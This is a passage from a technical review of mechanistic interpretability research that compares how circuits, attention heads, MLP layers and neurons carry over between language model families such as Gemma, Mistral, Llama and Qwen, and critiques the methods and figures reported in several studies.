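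A circuit can also combine several mechanisms without its score revealing this. Rai and colleagues searched for one circuit in Llama using an equal mix of addition problems and box questions. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, although the circuit for each task alone was nearly useless on the other. If two model families each have several mechanisms for a task, the choice of prompts can decide whether their circuits look alike. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their attribution scores before searching. This separated the two versions in all seven pairs where each version's circuit failed on the other, but for the other pairs it wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

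Li and Subramani studied how circuits vary from prompt to prompt on six tasks, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top 10% of parts as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. The table gives median reuse and average damage, pooled over the five models, with integrated gradients as the scoring method.

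| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were therefore consistent but hardly specific to their task, partly because there are so few MLP layers to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP layers, so a circuit of 10% of its components has 23, and MLP layers made up over 90% of the model's circuits. Any two circuits that each contained 23 of the 26 MLP layers would share at least 20 of them, for a $J$ of at least 0.77, whatever the tasks. High overlap at this level, between tasks or between families, may show only that the models depend on their MLP layers.

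Neuron circuits had the opposite pattern, which also held with RelP. The indirect-object task was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit didn't reduce accuracy. SAE features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons.

The 3.9% figure is consistent with the small, stable neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement if a task has a core of a few hundred neurons and a long tail that changes with every prompt. Ten percent of Llama 3.2 3B's neurons is 22,938, and 3.9% of that is about 900. Most of the neurons that vary probably have very small effects on the prompts where they appear. This suggests comparing model families using circuits much smaller than 10% of neurons and checking that the selected neurons recur across prompts.

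### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuits can differ even when the model performs the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues had five Pythia models complete repeated sequences such as "A B C D … A B C", which differed only in how common their tokens were in the training data. They searched for a circuit three times in each model at each of five frequency settings, which gave 75 circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had clearly different connections.

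The differences had no detectable function. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most frequency settings recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar results. Bayat Makou and colleagues call these differences "phantom specialization" and recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

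To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests found the difference in the six models where direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components. The tests would still have missed very small effects, and they didn't examine individual neurons. The seven failures that Rai and colleagues found don't contradict this result, because changing a question's structure may well require a different computation even though changing the frequency of its words does not.

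There may not be a single correct circuit. As Bayat Makou and colleagues and Yavuz recount, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that one circuit could support several interpretations, all of which met the usual criteria. An "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, shows how this can happen. One can compute it as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These procedures have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer. Yavuz also cites Chen and colleagues, who found structurally different yet faithful circuits for the same task in large language models. Yavuz's own disjoint neuron subsets are a similar case.

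If a model can have several valid circuits for a task, a search might return one in Gemma and a different one in Llama, even if both models contain both circuits.

### When a difference between families counts

Low overlap between circuits from two model families has at least three possible causes: variation within each model, errors in matching neurons, and a real difference in how the models work. Measuring the first two requires comparisons where there is no real difference. Comparing the circuits found from two halves of the prompts within each model measures the variation. Applying the same matching method to two training runs of one model measures the variation and the matching errors together.

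Suppose half-splits give a $J$ of 0.58 in both Gemma and Llama, and circuits from the two families overlap by 0.31 after matching. If two training runs of the same model overlap by only 0.35, matching accounts for most of the 0.27 gap, and the remaining 0.04 could easily be noise. When only one training run is available, the base and instruction-tuned versions of a model are a possible substitute, but a lenient one because they start from the same weights.

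Comparing families also requires more than one model from each. Li and Subramani measured the accuracy a model lost without its task circuit, subtracted the loss without a random set of components of the same size and type, and divided the difference by the model's original accuracy. The average was 0.47 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.49 for Llama 3.2 3B, but 0.63 for the instruction-tuned Gemma. Comparing the instruction-tuned Gemma with the base Llama could therefore make an effect of tuning look like a difference between families.

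One can avoid matching by comparing how circuits behave within each model. The next table uses figures from Rai and colleagues for two versions of the indirect-object task. One version has three people, and the other has two people and an extra sentence that mentions the right answer again. Each cell gives the faithfulness of the transferred circuit, then that of the circuit found on the same prompts.

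| Model | Extra-sentence circuit on three-person prompts | Three-person circuit on extra-sentence prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 against 0.56 | 0.72 against 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.73 against 0.98 | 0.91 against 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 0.56 against 0.77 | 0.87 against 0.84 |

In all three models, the extra-sentence circuit falls well short on three-person prompts. When the three-person circuit is tested on extra-sentence prompts, only Llama's counts as a failure. Its shortfall is 6.4 percentage points, but resampling the test prompts alone can produce a difference of 4.7, and the remaining 1.7 points are too few to support a claim about Llama's design. GPT-2's figures are also less reliable, because it answers only 61% to 68% of these prompts correctly, compared with at least 98% for Llama and Qwen.

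## Which findings carry over between model families

Two model families can share a behaviour, the algorithm behind it, the kinds of component that carry it out, or the exact circuit. For the sentence about Mary and John, the behaviour is completing it with "Mary", and the algorithm is to find the names and discard the repeated one. The kinds of component include name mover heads and S-inhibition heads. The exact circuit consists of particular components, such as head 9 of layer 9 in GPT-2 small. Behaviour often carries over between families, and there is good evidence that some algorithms and kinds of attention head do too, but almost none that exact circuits do.

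### Behaviour

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested five models from three families on ten tasks. The table shows accuracy on five of the tasks. An answer generally counted as correct only if the expected token was the model's top prediction.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
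| Three-term sums in digits | 96% | 91% | 92% | 82% | 67% |
| Three-term sums in words | 85% | 77% | 60% | 45% | 41% |
| Which operation comes first | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 100% | 100% | 86% | 43% | 100% |
| Naming a category ("Roses, and other…") | 99% | 98% | 79% | 30% | 98% |

On the last two tasks, the Qwen3 models differ far more from one another than Qwen3 8B does from Llama or Gemma. Matching models by size doesn't guarantee similar ability, since Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 1.7B have opposite strengths. A researcher who compared only these two could mistake a difference in ability for a difference between families.

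Shared mistakes can be more informative than shared successes, because a model can be wrong in many ways. In the two-hop questions, Yavuz found that Qwen, Llama and Gemma typically erred by stopping at the intermediate step, such as answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This is a hint that the three families approach these questions similarly, but two models with different mechanisms could easily both answer "Denmark" because it is the most obvious wrong answer.

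### Algorithms

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), by Curt Tigges, Michael Hanna and colleagues, was the main early study of whether algorithms persist. They followed several tasks, including identifying indirect objects and subject-verb agreement, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The heads doing a particular job sometimes changed during training, but their combined algorithm stayed the same. Models of different sizes also used the same algorithms and kinds of head, although larger models tended to have larger circuits.

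Pythia models share their training data and tokenizer and have nearly the same design, so this result concerns only one family. But if the heads in a single model's circuit can change while the algorithm stays the same, then two families can use the same algorithm with very different circuits.

*Towards Universality* (2024) compared transformers with Mamba, a model family with a very different design. Mamba models have no attention heads and carry information forward in a fixed-size state, which they update at every token. Junxuan Wang, Xuyang Ge and colleagues trained SAEs on both kinds of model and found that most features in one had a similar feature in the other.

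They also examined induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After "A B … A", the model predicts "B". Mamba's induction circuits were analogous in structure to those in transformers, except that Mamba writes a token's information into its state at the next position. The algorithm carried over even though Mamba has no attention heads. However, induction is very simple and helps predict almost any text, so it may be unusually likely to recur.

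It is less clear whether the arithmetic findings carry over, because the evidence for a "bag of heuristics" comes only from models that encode a number like 226 as one token.

### Kinds of attention head

Before 2025, researchers had identified several kinds of attention head in more than one model family. Catherine Olsson and colleagues described the best-known kind, induction heads, in transformers of many sizes in 2022, and GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit also contains some. In 2023, Rhys Gould and colleagues reported successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2. These heads turn a token such as "Monday" or "2" into the next one in its sequence.

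In 2024, Wenhao Wu and colleagues described retrieval heads, which are attention heads that copy relevant information from earlier in a long text. They found these heads in four model families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, where less than 5% of the attention heads were retrieval heads. Removing the retrieval heads made models fail to find facts in long texts, but removing other heads at random did not.

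That ablation matters because when a researcher scores 1,024 heads on, say, how often they copy text, one will score highest whether or not the model relies on it. A head's name also describes only what it does on the test. A head that copies facts from long documents may do something else on a ten-word sentence.

The most direct comparison of Gemma and Mistral is *A Implies B* (2024), which studies a small logic problem in Mistral 7B v0.1, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. A typical prompt contains two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts: A is true, B is false and D is true. A question about the truth value of C follows. After a few worked examples, the model has to write a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, here "A is true".

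The researchers analysed how the models choose the first token of the proof. Their corrupted prompt asked about E instead of C, which changes the correct first token from A to D. They patched attention heads and found four kinds, which work in this order:

1. Rule-locating heads find the rule about the variable in the question.
2. Rule-moving heads carry that information to the end of the prompt.
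3. Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant facts.
4. Decision heads attend to the variable that should start the proof.

The circuit in Gemma 2 9B consists of 13 heads. To test it, the researchers let only those heads run normally and froze all the others at their values from the corrupted prompt. The table gives the resulting logit difference as a share of its normal value. A value of −1 means the model favours the wrong variable as strongly as it normally favours the right one.

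| Heads running normally | Share of the normal logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | −1.00 |
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All except the rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All except the rule-moving heads | −0.40 |
| All except the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All except the decision heads | −1.11 |

The circuit therefore depends on all four kinds of head. Mistral 7B has the same four kinds, and both models reuse their rule-locating and decision heads for rules used later in the proof. *A Implies B* describes the mechanisms in the three models as "analogous but not identical".

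Gemma 2 27B differs from Gemma 2 9B in two ways. Some of its fact-processing heads affect the answer directly instead of working through the decision heads. It also has heads that respond to the words "and" and "or", which the researchers did not find to be important in the 9B model. This second difference may come from the task rather than model size. Gemma 2 27B received rules with both "and" and "or", while Gemma 2 9B and Mistral received only "or", so they could solve the problem without checking which word a rule contained.

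The same problem weakens the paper's suggestion that size may predict what a model can do better than family does. That suggestion rests partly on similarities between Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which are close in size but also solved the same version of the task.

The comparison also provides little evidence about neurons. In Gemma 2 9B, patching any single MLP layer other than the first mostly had an effect below 0.1, where 1 is a full change of answer. But the researchers let every MLP layer run freely when they tested the circuit. MLP layers can matter as a group even when each has little effect alone, as in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit.

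### MLP layers in four families

MLP layers play a much larger part in a task that depends on word meanings. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied sentences such as "The victim was examined by the", which calls for a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which calls for a thing or an event. They measured the average logit of about 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things and events.

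MLP layers were among the most important components of the circuits found in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, and the first MLP layer ranked highest or joint highest in all four. Each circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reached a faithfulness of 85%. The first MLP layer contributed little directly to the logits. It seems to prepare information about the verb, which later MLP layers turn into a preference for people or things. The attention heads mainly moved information from the verb to the end of the sentence.

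Gemma relied mostly on attention heads for the logic problem and on MLP layers for the nouns, and other families did the same in each case. The two studies used different versions of Gemma and different methods, but they suggest that the kind of component that matters depends more on the task than on the model family.

The circuits were much less alike. Qwen's circuit contained 1.74% of the model's connections, while the others contained 7% to 13% of theirs. Punzo and colleagues then tested each circuit on sentences from another dataset, first with the original nouns and then with names.

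| Accuracy | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New sentences, full model | 85% | 89% | 92% | 84% |
| New sentences, circuit | 95% | 91% | 70% | 33% |
| New sentences and names, full model | 86% | 94% | 84% | 94% |
| New sentences and names, circuit | 5% | 17% | 47% | 52% |

Qwen's small circuit did worst on the new sentences, and Punzo and colleagues suggest that its size makes it more sensitive to such changes. But it did best when the sentences were new and the answers were names, so size can't explain the whole pattern. With both changes, every circuit performed far worse than its full model. A circuit that doesn't work on a variation of its own task in the same model is a weak basis for claims about another family.

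In all four models, removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections lowered faithfulness below 0.1, while removing 20 random ones did much less damage. Each model therefore has a small set of essential connections and many others that vary more. The researchers did not match the essential connections between models, so we can say only that they are similar in general position and function.

### Neurons in Mistral, Gemma and Llama

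Most of the evidence that neuron-level findings carry over comes from applying one method separately to several models. Arora and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement in Llama and Gemma, and Yavuz did it for two-hop questions in Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Neither study included Mistral.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did include it in *H-Neurons*. They looked for neurons that predict when a model will give a false answer. For each model, they collected true and false answers to trivia questions and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output on the answer tokens. They then trained a simple classifier with a penalty that pushes most neurons' weights to zero, and selected the neurons that remained. The table shows this classifier's accuracy and, in brackets, the accuracy of a classifier using the same number of random neurons. The last column is for questions about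 things that don't exist.

| Model | Selected per 100,000 neurons | Trivia questions | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 35 | 78% (62%) | 91% (81%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 1 | 81% (61%) | 87% (57%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 77% (62%) | 72% (57%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 84% (65%) | 96% (58%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70% (56%) | 43% (51%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 83% (68%) | 97% (70%) |

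The selected neurons did better than random ones on the trivia questions in every model, and on the questions about invented things in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. When Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors between 0 and 3, larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in to a user's doubts and obey harmful instructions, though the effect did not always grow steadily.

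These results show that a few neurons are related to a broad behaviour in a similar way in all three families, but not that the neurons do the same thing. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of neurons, but the method selected about 160 in Mistral and about nine in Llama. Part of this difference may come from how strongly the penalty acted in each model. The results also concern prediction and general tendencies, so they don't reveal the steps by which a model produces a false answer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* investigates whether such neurons exist, and its authors have published lists of neurons for two models.

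Other neuron-level studies of Mistral don't identify a circuit either. Gerstner and Schütze compared Mistral's neuron weights with those of other models, and Kong and colleagues showed that Mistral relies on negative gate readings. Neither study traced a task through Mistral's neurons and matched them with neurons in Gemma. *A Implies B* compares the two families on one task, but only at the level of attention heads, so there is little neuron-level evidence for comparing them.

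### Which tasks share a circuit

Kisako and colleagues compared how the circuits within each model relate to one another, rather than matching circuits between models. For each task, they took the top 2.5% of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers as the circuit. They then tested each circuit on all ten tasks in the same model and grouped circuits that had similar faithfulness scores across the tasks.

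In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the circuits for sums in digits and sums in words behaved alike, although the prompts share few tokens. Circuits for grammar generally did poorly on arithmetic, and vice versa. Finding the first operation in "6 + 2 * 5" seems similar to finding the head word of a phrase, but neither task's circuit worked for the other. The inputs alone don't explain which circuits behaved alike, because the circuit for solving a sum differed from the one for spelling out the same sum in words.

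The researchers compared the groupings between models using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. The average over the ten pairs of models was between 0.45 and 0.63, depending on the number of groups.

A disagreement about only one or two tasks is enough to produce these scores. If one model's ten tasks form two groups of five, and another model's groups are the same except that one task has moved, the index is 0.597, which is also the study's median for two groups. If two tasks have moved from the same group, the index is 0.294, the study's lowest value for two groups.

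This supports the idea that models organise tasks in similar ways, with some reservations. Three of the five models are from the Qwen3 family, so three of the ten pairs are within one family, and the published averages don't separate these from the cross-family pairs. The study also includes circuits for tasks that a model performed poorly, such as category naming in Qwen3 1.7B. Most importantly, two models could group their tasks in the same way while using unrelated components.

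### Mapping a circuit onto another model

Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment tests whether a circuit in one model can predict a circuit in another. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, start with a list $s$ of importance scores for the attention heads and MLP layers of a small source model. A matrix $W$ converts this list into scores for the components of a larger target model, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each one into a number between 0 and 1:

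$$m = \sigma(sW), \qquad \tilde a_j = m_j\,a_j^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_j)\,a_j^{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $\tilde a_j$ is the activation that the method writes into target component $j$. Suppose the source has two components with scores 3 and 0, and the first row of $W$ is (1, −1, 0). The target's three scores are 3, −3 and 0, which become 0.95, 0.05 and 0.5. The activation written into the first target component is then almost entirely clean, the second is almost entirely corrupted, and the third is an equal mixture of the two.

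Training adjusts $W$ so that the target's predictions stay close to those of its clean run, and a penalty on the average of $m$ discourages keeping everything. The researchers train $W$ on some tasks and can then apply it to a new one. They rank the target's components by the predicted scores and measure faithfulness for circuits of many sizes. The final score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better.

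The table gives the results for multiple-choice questions. "Direct" means a circuit found by scoring the target itself, and "transferred" is the best result from the three training arrangements. The last column subtracts the score of a random, untrained $W$ from both, using the paper's rounded figures.

| Source → target | Random | Transferred | Direct | Transferred ÷ direct | After subtracting random |
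|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report the uncorrected percentages. A random matrix would score 22% to 25% on that measure in Qwen, so almost nothing transferred between the Qwen models on this task. The first Llama result is much better, but the direct method did unusually badly in the 3B model, which made it easy to match. Scale doesn't explain why Qwen did worse, since model size roughly triples in both cases, from 0.5B to 1.5B in Qwen and from 1B to 3B in Llama.

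Across the six tasks in the Llama 1B-to-3B pair, the transferred circuits averaged 0.44 on tasks left out of training, compared with 0.38 for direct circuits. The researchers also shuffled the source scores to check whether the method uses them. On most tasks, shuffling brought the result close to the random score of 0.25. But on an easy science test, shuffled scores still gave 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the best real ones. More than half of the improvement over random on that test didn't depend on which source components were important, so the trained matrix must have learned which target components are useful in general.

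Both models in each of the six pairs come from the same family. The method doesn't require this, because it passes only the list of scores from one model to the other, so a test from Gemma to Mistral should be possible. Extending the method to neurons would be harder, because a matrix from the 239,616 neurons of Gemma 2 2B to the 458,752 of Mistral 7B would have about 110 billion entries, far more than the number of parameters in the two models.

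### The reported overlap between GPT-2 and Llama

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, compared circuits across families and reported high overlaps. They trained transcoders on GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models and searched for circuits made of the learned features. They then matched features between models by the correlation of their activations and measured the overlap between the circuits' connections with the Jaccard index. On arithmetic modulo 113, the index was 0.68 between GPT-2 and Llama.

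Several of these figures are impossible if each connection can match only one other, because the Jaccard index can't exceed the size of the smaller circuit divided by the size of the larger one. The paper doesn't specify which GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models it compared across families, so the table uses the pair of listed circuits that allows the highest overlap.

| Pair, modular arithmetic | Reported | Connections in each circuit | Highest possible |
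|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 623 and 1,847 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 623 and 3,412 | 0.18 |
| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 2,534 and 3,412 | 0.74 |
| Llama 7B and Llama 70B | 0.82 | 3,412 and 8,923 | 0.38 |

Only the figure for Pythia and Llama is possible, and it would require about 99% of the Pythia circuit's connections to have a match. A rule that let one connection match several others could produce higher values, but Uddin and colleagues don't describe such a rule. They also don't give a minimum correlation for a match, a margin of error, or a chance baseline like the one Gurnee and colleagues used for neurons.

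It is also unclear what the GPT-2 circuits explain. The paper reports that the circuit in GPT-2 small preserves 97% of the model's accuracy on modular arithmetic, but doesn't report that accuracy. In the MIB benchmark, the same model got none of the ordinary addition problems right. If its accuracy on modular arithmetic is also very low, the circuit might have little to do with arithmetic.

Uddin and colleagues caution against claims of universal circuits and acknowledge that their method leaves out attention. Their matching and reporting don't justify the coefficients, so the coefficients shouldn't count as evidence that circuits carry over from GPT-2 to Llama.

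### Why transfer is partial

Researchers have suggested several reasons why models share some mechanisms and not others, but existing comparisons usually change several factors at once.

If a task has only one efficient solution, different models should converge on it. *A Implies B* offers a partial test, because it also studies three-layer transformers trained only on the logic problem. These small models reached nearly perfect accuracy with a different algorithm from the one found in Gemma and Mistral. They began computing the answer before reaching the question, and their components combined steps that the larger models keep separate. So the task alone doesn't determine the algorithm. But the larger models' algorithm uses a chain of four heads, each of which depends on the output of the one before, and such a chain needs at least four layers. The small models therefore could not have used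 it in the same form, whatever their training data.

Large models learn from overlapping collections of web text, which could lead them to similar solutions. Differences in training data can't fully explain why models differ, since Gurnee and colleagues found that few neurons match between GPT-2 models trained on the same text. The Mamba comparison doesn't separate the effects of data from those of task demands, because Pythia and the first Mamba models learned from the same public text collection, the Pile. Shared data could therefore explain some of their similar features.

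Some differences separate older architectures from newer ones. For example, Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers partially cancel each other in the newer families but not in GPT-2. Architecture may not be the only cause, because the newer models were also trained on far more text.

Models whose tokenizers split words or numbers differently may need extra steps to put the pieces back together. Researchers often avoid this difference through their choice of prompts. Punzo and colleagues started with 16,305 sentence pairs and kept 9,532 in which the important words were single tokens in all four models. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results apply only to words that every tokenizer keeps whole.

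Random variation between training runs, and between searches in a single model, could also explain part of any low overlap between Gemma and Mistral.

To separate these factors, researchers could train a set of small models that differ in one respect at a time: the seed, the training text, the tokenizer or the type of MLP. They could use the same method to search for the same circuit in each model. Small models would take less compute to train, though some tasks, including the two-hop questions, might be too hard for them.
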